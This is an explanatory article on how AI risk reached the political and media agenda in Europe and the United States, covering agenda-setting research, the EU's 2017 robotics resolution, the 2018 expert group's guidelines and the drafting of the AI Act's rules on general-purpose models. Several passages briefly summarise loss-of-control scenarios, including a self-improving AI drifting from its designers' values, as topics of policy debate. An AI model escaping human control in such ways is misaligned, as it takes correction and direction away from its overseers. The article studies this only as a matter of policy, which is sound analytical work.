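# AI risk on the political and media agenda in Europe and the United States

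## What does it mean for AI risk to be on the agenda?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm, from a hiring program that discriminates against women to machines that people can no longer control. Politicians and journalists in Europe and the United States took up the subject slowly during the 2010s and much faster after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Union (EU), which has 27 member countries, adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has relied on presidential orders, federal agencies and state laws.

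Political scientists call the set of issues that get serious attention an agenda. In *Crashing and Creeping* (2006), Princen and Rhinard explained that there are several agendas, depending on whose attention is meant. The media agenda consists of the issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda of those that citizens think important, and the policy agenda of those that institutions are actively deciding on. Citizens may worry about AI while their parliament debates pensions, and a committee may spend months on a technical AI bill that no newspaper reports. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get onto these agendas. An issue's salience is the attention it gets relative to other issues.

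People have limited attention and do not allocate it in proportion to danger. According to Alexandrova and Carammia's (2016) review of EU research, *Configuración de la Agenda en la Unión Europea*, policymakers tend to ignore a problem for as long as they can and then overreact once it passes some threshold. Whether a risk is on the agenda is therefore poor evidence of how large it is.

### The Chapel Hill study

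Researchers first tested the influence of news on the public agenda during the 1968 US presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts in Chapel Hill, a university town in North Carolina. They interviewed 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, because they expected campaign news to affect such people most. They asked each person to name the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, they collected news from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political coverage: five newspapers, two weekly magazines and the evening broadcasts of two television networks. They sorted the answers and the news into the same 15 categories, and separated major news items, such as a lead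 story or a television report of at least 45 seconds, from minor ones.

The emphasis of the news and the concerns of voters matched almost perfectly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the correlation was .967 for major items and .979 for minor ones. McCombs and Shaw also tested whether voters notice mainly the news about their own candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' concerns matched the coverage as a whole more closely than the coverage of their candidate.

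McCombs and Shaw did not call this proof. Voters and editors might have been reacting separately to the same events, or editors might have been serving interests that readers already had. The researchers thought the first explanation unlikely because most voters see a national campaign only through the media, and the second unlikely because earlier research had found that journalists and their audiences disagree about what is news. Both arguments are reasonable, but a survey taken in a single month cannot establish whether the coverage or the concern came first. The correlation also varied a great deal by outlet, from .30 for the major items in *Time* magazine to .96 for those in the *New York Times*. The paper's tables list only five policy issues, and a correlation near 1 is much easier to get with five points than with fifty.

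Later work supports a weaker version of the finding. In an overview of the field, McCombs puts most such correlations at .50 or better. In Sweden, the political scientists Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck found that issues with heavy news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found no such effect for issues low on the media agenda. A handful of articles a year on an unusual subject such as human extinction through AI may therefore not change public concern at all.

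### Framing

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Later research found that the press also has some influence on what people think. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how scholars moved from studying which issues get attention to studying which features of an issue get it. This brought their work close to the study of framing, which means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another.

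*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) distinguishes three frames in American debate between 2017 and 2019: AI as a source of economic growth, as a contest with China, and as an ethical problem of bias, accountability and rights. The frame affects what people ask for. Someone who sees a contest with China asks for research money, while someone who sees an ethical problem is more likely to ask for regulation. The frame also affects which officials take charge, and a trade ministry will not write the same bill as a justice ministry. Two countries can therefore give AI equal attention while dealing with quite different problems.

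### Problems, proposals and politics

An issue needs more than attention to become law. The best-known account of what else it needs is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Mucciaroni recounts in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that Kingdon had interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly on health and transport. Kingdon's book describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work out proposals. The political stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood.

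A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and the political will to act are all present. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that proposals may have to exist before anyone in power is interested, because policymakers' attention often moves on before there is time to draft something from scratch. Events therefore do not follow the textbook order, in which officials spot a problem, commission options and choose the best. This gives a role to the people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who spend years promoting a favoured solution and attach it to whatever problem comes up. On this account, an alarming accident with an AI system changes little if nobody has a workable bill ready.

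Kingdon's framework is easy to use loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or later statements of the framework, but only 334 of them applied it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that analysts use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. The main danger is circular reasoning, in which analysts infer from a law's passage that a policy window was open, then use the window to explain the law. The idea of a window explains something only if analysts can identify what opened it without pointing to the law, and can also recognise windows that closed with nothing done.

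### How the EU makes its agenda

Kingdon was writing about Washington, and the EU differs from it in several ways. First, members of the European Parliament cannot introduce bills. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation. A risk that the Commission leaves out of its draft can still be added by amendment, but if the Commission proposes nothing on a subject, the EU passes no law on it.

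In the usual EU procedure, Commission officials draft a law, normally after consulting governments, companies and other interested groups. The Commission sends the draft to the European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit. These two bodies decide whether it becomes law. Each works out its own amendments, the Parliament mainly in committee. Negotiators for both then meet the Commission in closed sessions, known as trilogues, to agree on a common text, and both bodies vote on the result. The Council usually needs a qualified majority, meaning 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one government can seldom block a law alone. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to pass its own laws.

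The second difference is the audience. Princen and Rhinard doubt that the EU has a public agenda in the ordinary sense, because it has no pan-European news media and fewer people protest in Brussels than in national capitals. They describe two routes onto the EU's agenda that don't begin with voters. Issues come "from above" when national leaders, meeting as the European Council, respond to a shared shock. They come "from below" when specialists in Commission expert groups and Council working parties build up technical proposals until ministers have to deal with them.

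Smoking reached the EU agenda from below. In the 1980s the Commission wanted to act against tobacco, but its powers over health were weak, and the treaties later ruled out harmonising national laws on public health grounds. So the Commission framed smoking as a single-market issue, arguing that differing national rules obstructed trade. This worked for labels and tar limits, but not for a full ban on tobacco advertising. Germany challenged the ban in court, and in 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled it, ruling that its contribution to the single market was unclear. The AI Act rests mainly on the same single-market power, which helps explain why so much of it reads like product regulation.

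Bioterrorism reached the EU agenda from above, when EU leaders meeting in Ghent called for joint action after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Health, police and civil-protection officials then each adapted their existing plans, producing three largely unconnected sets of measures. According to Princen and Rhinard, issues raised from above typically lose momentum when leaders turn to something else, while proposals from below typically meet opposition once more people are involved. Princen (2007) also argues that agenda-setting in the EU is largely a matter of advocates moving an issue to the institution most favourable to their side.

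Brussels is somewhat less insulated from public opinion than this picture suggests. Koop, Reh and Bressanelli, in *Agenda-setting under pressure*, examined which bills the Commission marked as priorities in its yearly programmes between 1999 and 2019, and found that the Commission favoured issues that Europe's citizens considered important. The concerns of governing parties had no clear independent effect. The study doesn't measure who first thought of the bills, so experts may still supply the ideas while public concern affects which ones the Commission prioritises.

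### How the American system differs

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that its subject is on the agenda. Committee time is scarcer, and committee chairs decide which subjects get a hearing. Officials, executives or researchers testify at these sessions, which are usually public and need not lead to a bill or a vote. To become law, a bill has to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes, and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

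Presidents can act sooner by executive order, which tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. An order cannot give agencies powers that require a statute, and the next president can cancel it. The fifty state legislatures can also regulate AI within their borders unless federal law overrides them. An advocate who fails to persuade a Senate committee can try the White House or a state legislature, so a count of federal laws misses much of what American governments do about AI.

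The evidence is mixed on whether American politics is also more open to pressure from voters. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research in which US state legislators respond strongly to public opinion, and contrast it with Europe's disciplined parties. Swedish voters, for instance, followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. But Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead congressional priorities. Schiff also compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress, and found that public attention predicted later attention in Congress only for AI in general and for its economic side, not for its ethics. Schiff cautions that this does not prove public attention was the cause.

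### AI, present harms and catastrophic risk

People who say that "AI is on the agenda" may mean any of three things. The broadest is any attention to AI, whether hopeful, worried or neither. Bruinsma and colleagues found a Swedish opinion piece on linking military and civilian research that mentioned AI once, in a list with cyber security and robotics. A keyword search counts it as an article about AI, though it contains nothing about AI's dangers.

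Attention to present harms is narrower, covering damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and disinformation. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors called on people to focus on such concrete harms, in a statement published by the DAIR Institute, a research organisation.

They were answering an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published that same month. Its signatories asked for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful models. The letter is a good example of attention to catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The most extreme catastrophe would be human extinction. The signatories raised concerns about losing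 control of civilisation, but also about propaganda and lost jobs, so even this letter does not fall wholly into one category.

Many researchers use a simpler division. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted articles into short-term risk, meaning concrete, current problems, and long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential ones. This is workable for newspaper opinion pieces, but it ties the size of a harm to when it would happen. A prediction of catastrophe within three years fits neither category well, and a count of "long-term risk" may include distant worries that are not catastrophic.

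### What the usual indicators can show

Nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers count things that should go with it:

- Article counts are good at showing when interest in a subject rises or falls. They are bad at showing how much of it is real. Of 318 Swedish opinion pieces that matched Bruinsma and colleagues' search terms, only 74 turned out to be about AI. Counts also grow when an archive adds newspapers.
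- The share of articles corrects for the size of a newspaper or archive, which makes it the better measure for comparing countries. It still depends on the kind of text. In Schiff's data the ethics frame appears in 5 per cent of the public's tweets about AI, 28 per cent of Congress's and 68 per cent of the *New York Times* articles. A long article simply has more room for a matching word than a tweet has, so those three figures do not rank the three groups by concern.
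- Speeches in parliament reveal what politicians choose to raise, including those in opposition who cannot pass anything. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, used a language model to help sort more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 policy topics. AI is not one of the 21, so finding it takes a further search. Sorting speeches is also hard for people: three human coders reached an agreement of only .59 to .68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. And much talk can go with little power to decide, as when a national parliament debates a law that the EU is writing.
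- Hearings show that a committee gave a subject some of its limited time, and witness lists indicate whose view of the problem it wanted to hear. They do not show agreement or any intention to legislate. Comparing totals across the Atlantic is risky, because the US Congress and the European Parliament use hearings differently.
- Laws passed are the firmest evidence that institutions decided something. But they come late, often years after the attention that led to them, and a simple tally gives a state law on faked election videos the same weight as the AI Act. Attention that ends in a decision not to regulate leaves no trace in the tally.
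- Survey answers are the only direct evidence here of what citizens think, and the wording decides what they measure. "How worried are you about AI?" prompts an opinion that the respondent may not have held a minute earlier. The polling company Gallup's open question about the most important problem facing the country, which agenda-setting researchers have long used, comes closer to salience. A person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and, asked the open question, name the price of food.

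## What did European institutions count as an AI risk before ChatGPT?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on robots and AI. Its main concern was who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, victims have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two. Members feared that these rules would fail for machines that learn, because a robot might cause harm through something it had learned after leaving the factory. There would then be no manufacturing defect, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen the accident.

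The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asks the Commission to study six remedies, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. The most famous is a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robot itself liable. Members suggested this only for the long run and said that, for the time being, a human must be responsible. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution was only a request, and the Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

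### The warning about human survival

Only one sentence in the resolution mentions the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. It is in the recitals, the opening clauses that give the reasons for a text and impose no obligations.

An earlier version was far more alarming. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Mady Delvaux (2016), the Luxembourg socialist responsible for drafting the text as rapporteur, wrote that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. She warned that, if nobody prepared for this, it could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". An amendment from the legal affairs committee, dated to October 2016 by the legislation-tracking site Parltrack (2016), would have kept the warning but moved the danger to "some future point". The adopted text omits the recital's references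 to control and survival and replaces "a few decades" with "the long-term".

The members' other changes make it less clear that they were striking catastrophic risk from the agenda. They also cut Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity", her passing reference to self-aware robots and her call for governments to consider a basic income, so they seem to have disliked bold claims about the future in general. They added a statement that humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times, and a call for research into possible long-term risks, where Delvaux had wanted research with quick, verifiable results. Neither addition had much practical weight, since the law they requested was to cover legal questions foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, starting with liability.

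### The expert group

The European Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, after national leaders in the European Council had called for a European approach. The strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), opens by saying that AI "is not science fiction" and gives virtual assistants and self-driving vehicles as examples. It dealt with risk mostly under the last of its three aims, which European Sources Online's *Artificial intelligence for Europe* summarises as more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework.

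The Commission asked a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to work out the ethics. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, contain a section on "critical concerns" with five headings: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, governments scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

Under that heading the experts named three possibilities: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a system that can do many kinds of tasks, unlike the narrow AI of 2018. In a footnote, they explained that if such a system designs a more powerful successor, which then designs another, nothing guarantees that the human values built in by its first designers will survive. This loss-of-control argument is fairly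 technical for an official document. The experts conceded that such scenarios seemed very distant and perhaps very improbable, but argued that because the harm could be very high, it was worth spending resources now to reduce the uncertainty.

The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) said that one subsection had been "highly controversial" among its drafters, and asked the public for views. The consultation drew over 500 comments, according to the Commission.

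The final guidelines of April 2019 replace the subsection with a short paragraph, which acknowledges that critical long-term concerns are imaginable and recommends assessing them regularly. The guidelines omit the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' values. They mention AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence only in a footnote, as examples that some members took seriously and many others thought unrealistic.

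### Who cut the long-term risks?

*No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, gives the fullest account of the dispute and draws on interviews with several members. They counted 26 representatives of companies and industry associations in the group, against four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger told them that he and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as a leading force behind the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

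The section on long-term risks had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. If that is right, corporate lobbying explains at most part of this cut. But the article quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi, and much of its account comes from Metzinger, who lost both arguments. The draft's wording confirms that members disagreed, but not who disagreed with whom. The article also overstates the result by describing the section as having disappeared completely.

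Metzinger (2019) repeated these complaints in slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and saying that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) reports working with Metzinger on text that did not reach the final version, and quotes him as saying that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi also sat in the group, had other priorities. Its *Laying down the law on AI* welcomed the guidelines as a first step and asked the EU to concentrate next on human rights.

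### The White Paper

The guidelines were voluntary, but in February 2020 the Commission set out its ideas for binding rules in a White Paper, a document that governments publish to test a policy before drafting a law. It divided the harms of AI into material ones, such as injury and damage to property, and immaterial ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. New obligations would mainly apply to "high-risk" AI, which normally meant AI that was used in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and for a risky purpose. A program that schedules hospital appointments would usually not qualify, because scheduling is not usually a risky use.

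Two months later, two ethicists from the expert group wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the White Paper had disappointed many members of the group, and complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission later dropped the sector test but kept the idea that risk depends on what people use an AI system for.

### How the 2021 proposal worked

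In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, modelled on the EU product-safety law that governs goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers set general safety requirements for these goods, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks that the product complies, sometimes with an outside inspector, and attaches the CE mark that allows its sale throughout the EU. National authorities can later order an unsafe product off the market.

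The Commission applied this to software by sorting uses of AI into four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: the proposal banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and some kinds of manipulation. It also banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions.
- High risk: this tier covered AI in products that already needed a safety check, such as medical devices, and uses in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers had to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.
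- Limited risk: people had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording.
- Minimal risk: everything else, such as spam filters and video games, carried no new duties.

Parliament and Council kept the four levels in the law they agreed in December 2023 (Csernatoni, 2024, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

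Regulating uses made sense because the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or pick out protesters in a crowd, and it would be odd to impose the same rules on both. But this approach depends on providers knowing what their systems are for. The proposal assigned each system to a tier according to its "intended purpose", defined as the use that its provider specified, for example in the instructions or sales material.

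GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, had no such purpose. It could summarise a contract, write a poem or answer questions about chemistry. If a software company had used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the company would have had to document the system, examine the data behind it and reduce its risks, because hiring was on the high-risk list. OpenAI had trained the model and was the only party able to inspect or change it thoroughly, but it would have had none of these duties because it had not offered GPT-3 as a hiring tool. A non-binding recital encouraged suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with companies further down the supply chain.

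The upper risk tiers also did not cover dangerous abilities in a model itself. If GPT-3 had been able to help someone make a weapon, that alone would not have placed it in any of them. The Commission could not have fixed this by updating the high-risk list, because it could only add uses within the eight areas already there. Bringing in general models required an amendment by Parliament and the Council, which they later made.

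### The United States in the same years

The White House considered the same long-term question in October 2016, between Delvaux's draft and the Parliament's vote. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of President Barack Obama's National Science and Technology Council discussed the fear that AI might become more intelligent than people and escape their control. The committee concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, while funding long-term research and watching for milestones in AI's progress.

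The Europeans reached a similar position, but the White House gave its reasons, while the Parliament only shortened a sentence. The officials' argument is reasonable if small and large risks have the same remedies, but much weaker if a catastrophe would need different ones, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

Schiff tracked the innovation, competition and ethics frames from 2017 to 2019 in tweets from the public and from Congress, and in 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Each frame had a list of keywords, and a text counted under every frame for which it contained at least one keyword. Schiff then compared weekly totals to see whether a rise in one group's attention went together with a rise in another's in the same week or over the next two.

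At the start of 2017, members of Congress who tweeted about AI almost never used the ethics frame. By the end of 2019, about half of their AI tweets used it, a larger share than used the innovation frame. The competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. However, these shares are based on only 1,477 tweets, less than one per member per year.

Voters do not seem to have caused the turn to ethics. In weeks when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than normal, Congress tweeted about it roughly 22 per cent more. The increase was 20 per cent for the innovation frame, 13 per cent for ethics and under 4 per cent for competition, and the ethics increase could easily be chance. Coverage in the *New York Times* was also clearly linked to Congress's attention to innovation, but its link to attention to ethics was not statistically significant. People who use the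 hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, and many of them probably work in the industry.

None of this measures attention to catastrophic risk. Schiff treats safety as one theme within the ethics frame and notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame became popular only later. Tweets about racist facial recognition and about losing control of a superintelligence could both count as ethics.

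### Was Europe early?

American politicians took up bias and accountability at about the same time as the Commission's experts, but Europe was ahead in turning these concerns into a general bill. Members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, which would have required large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms, but it did not pass.

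The AI risks Europe took up early were mainly risks to safety and fundamental rights. Its lead on catastrophic risk was much weaker. In 2016 Delvaux raised concerns about human survival in an official draft, and in 2018 the expert group described how a self-improving system might escape its designers' values. Both warnings were cut back before the final texts, and the 2021 proposal took up neither.

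The two sets overlap a little. The proposal covered AI that helps run power and water supplies, because a failure could endanger many people at once. It also required that a human overseer be able to halt any high-risk system, with a "stop" button or similar. But the overseer's role was to catch errors made by a tool doing a known job, such as a program that wrongly rejects a loan. The proposal did not cover military AI.

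## How did the most capable models come to be covered by the AI Act?

EU governments began work on general-purpose AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. At first they treated it as a commercial question of which company has to obey the law when one builds a language model and another turns it into a product.

That year a working party of national officials reviewed the Commission's proposal for the Council. Several governments pointed out that it put most duties on the provider of the finished system, although AI software often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Slovenia had to find a compromise because it held the Council's presidency. The presidency rotates between countries every six months, and its holder chairs the meetings and writes new drafts.

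### Three drafts in the Council

Under Slovenia's proposal, described in a November 2021 progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a company that gave a general-purpose system a specific purpose and put it on the market would count as the provider. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces part of the accompanying recital, under which systems for tasks such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating have no "intended purpose" in the law's sense. Developers such as OpenAI would have escaped the high-risk duties, much as they would have under the Commission's proposal, but Slovenia made the exemption explicit.

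Slovenia reasoned that the developer of a general system may have little influence over whether a customer's product complies. This is fair for some duties, since OpenAI cannot make sure that recruiters double-check the rejections made by a hiring program built on its model. The argument does not hold for checking the model's training data, which only the developer can do.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French text of 13 May deleted the Slovenian article and gave some high-risk duties to developers whose general-purpose systems might be put to high-risk uses. The stated aim was to share responsibility fairly along the supply chain.

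Outside groups also wanted the Act to make developers responsible for the models they train. The Future of Life Institute was asking EU lawmakers to regulate general-purpose systems before it organised the pause letter. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru and other critics of that letter, who disagreed with the institute about much else, also called for general-purpose AI to stay in the Act.

The Czech presidency, which followed the French, kept developers covered by the law but postponed the details. The Commission would later specify which high-risk rules applied to general-purpose systems, and how, in an implementing act (a set of detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would first have had to carry out a detailed impact assessment.

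The 27 governments adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to a later note by the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In the Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Czech deputy prime minister Ivan Bartoš called the position a delicate balance between innovation and citizens' fundamental rights. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but it had no effect on the general-purpose provisions, which were unchanged from the Czech text of late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

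All three drafts kept the Commission's assumption that a system's risk depends on how it is used. A general-purpose system, however powerful, mattered to the Council because someone might use it for hiring or policing.

### The Parliament turns to models

The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared, so its members spent the first half of 2023 amending the Act while the chatbot was in the news every day. They adopted their text on 14 June and began trilogues the same evening.

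The Parliament added an article on "foundation models", large models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Unlike the Council's version, the article applied to the model itself, before anyone had built it into a product, and put the requirements directly into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article had no special tier for the most powerful models.

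Companies objected quickly. In the *Open letter AI Act*, European business leaders asked EU decision-makers to revise the latest version of the Act, arguing that Europe's future depended on being at the forefront of technologies such as generative AI. In Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*, start-up groups asked lawmakers not to write new provisions for every AI application that "stirs up public attention", and gave ChatGPT as an example. They thought the Commission's original proposal already dealt with generative AI.

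Fifteen industry associations wanted any rules for foundation models to cover only the models' high-risk applications, not "the underlying technology as such". The group was led by CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. On this point, the large American companies and European start-ups wanted nearly the same thing. The associations complained that both the Parliament and the governments had departed from the Act's original approach.

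### Von der Leyen's speech

On 13 September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave her yearly speech to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She talked about inflation, labour shortages, migration and Ukraine, and spent a few minutes on AI. After mentioning its benefits for health care, productivity and the climate, she read out a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

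The head of the EU's executive was now repeating a stronger warning than the one the Parliament had removed from its robotics resolution seven years earlier, and she was doing so in the most prominent speech of the European political year. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

Her proposals were much less dramatic. She asked the Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and said it was already a blueprint for the whole world. She suggested an international panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on AI's risks and benefits. She praised the voluntary safety rules that seven American companies had accepted, and promised European start-ups access to the EU's supercomputers. She did not ask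 for any change to the Act to deal with the risk of extinction. Although the speech is good evidence that the Commission had begun to talk about catastrophic risk, it does little to show that this concern had influenced the bill.

Csernatoni asked whose interests such warnings serve and called for more concrete evidence that AI threatens human existence. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decision-making, argues that the warnings serve the AI industry. He compares AI executives with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which fought regulation by asking for more research into a harm that already existed. AI firms, he says, instead talk up a harm that does not exist yet, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control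 their inventions.

Kayser-Bril is right that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause, and that von der Leyen went from talking about extinction to talking about voluntary rules within moments. But he overstates how new the idea was. He writes that only a few years ago policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven ones, but the Commission's own expert group discussed self-improving AI in 2018. The lobbying on the Act also doesn't fit his argument well. Industry groups told EU negotiators that the danger lay in particular uses and that the models themselves needed no special rules. If talk of extinction was meant to protect companies from regulation, it did not work well in Brussels, because the Act placed additional duties on the most powerful models.

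### The non-paper of November 2023

By the autumn, the negotiators were discussing a graduated scheme with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Italy, France and Germany, three of the EU's largest countries, then opposed it in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The text is a non-paper, which governments use to circulate a position without formally committing to it.

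The three governments argued that the AI Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lay in what people did with AI systems. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", which would have worked as follows:

- Every developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model. It would include such things as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, studies of bias and the results of security tests.
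- A new AI governance body would help to write guidelines and could check how developers applied them.
- Companies could report suspected breaches of the code of conduct to this body, and the authority would make them public.
- Nobody would face penalties at first. Sanctions could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches during an observation period, and only after a further impact assessment.

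This would have been mandatory only in a narrow sense, because developers would have had to publish a document but not make a dangerous model any safer.

The disagreement with the Parliament was also about how to prevent misuse. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon will not comply with the Act, so the law can usefully reach only the developer. The three governments seem to have seen this problem, since they suggested security testing to protect foundation models against abuse, but they were willing to rely on codes of conduct to solve it.

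They also rejected a two-tier system with stricter rules for the largest models, even though the largest developers were American and most European ones would have been spared the stricter rules. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they argued that people might trust smaller European providers less if the code bound only the major ones.

Two European companies that were building foundation models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, lobbied against binding rules for such models. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The company did not exist in May 2022, when France's presidency proposed putting duties on developers. A presidency is supposed to broker a deal among all the governments, so the 2022 draft may never have been France's own preference. Still, by the time of the non-paper, France had a company that it hoped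 could compete with OpenAI, and this is the most obvious reason for its change of position. It is harder to judge how much the companies' lobbying added to an ambition that the governments already had. The non-paper opens with the hope that European players will carry "our voice and values" in the global race.

For a few weeks it looked as though the opposition might succeed. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described the non-paper as a U-turn that made a compromise on a graduated system less likely. The Parliament insisted that the final text include rules for foundation models. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would regard the Act as a "historic failure" if it dropped these models.

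### The compromise

That same day, the Spanish presidency sent the national governments a compromise in a restricted note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note contains most of the structure that later became law.

It covered models directly, as the Parliament wanted, and called them "general-purpose AI models". All developers of these models would have a few basic duties, such as documenting the model, respecting copyright and summarising the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties. This was the two-tier system that France, Germany and Italy had just rejected.

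The three governments got some of what they wanted. The presidency stressed that the text contained "only very limited obligations" and that developers could meet them by following codes of practice. A footnote proposed a recital about model cards. Unlike the governments' codes of conduct, these codes were a way to comply with legal duties, and a company that ignored them would still have to show the Commission that it complied in another way. Spain also asked governments whether they would accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, which would help companies such as Mistral that let anyone download many of their models.

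The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended with a deal on 9 December. The negotiators made several changes to the Spanish draft:

- The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This was the figure in an order that US president Joe Biden had signed in October. The final law uses 10^25, a tenth of that.
- The draft also treated a model as having a significant market impact once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the final law this became one of several criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model.
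- The draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standardised methods. The final law has a specific duty to do this only for models with systemic risk.

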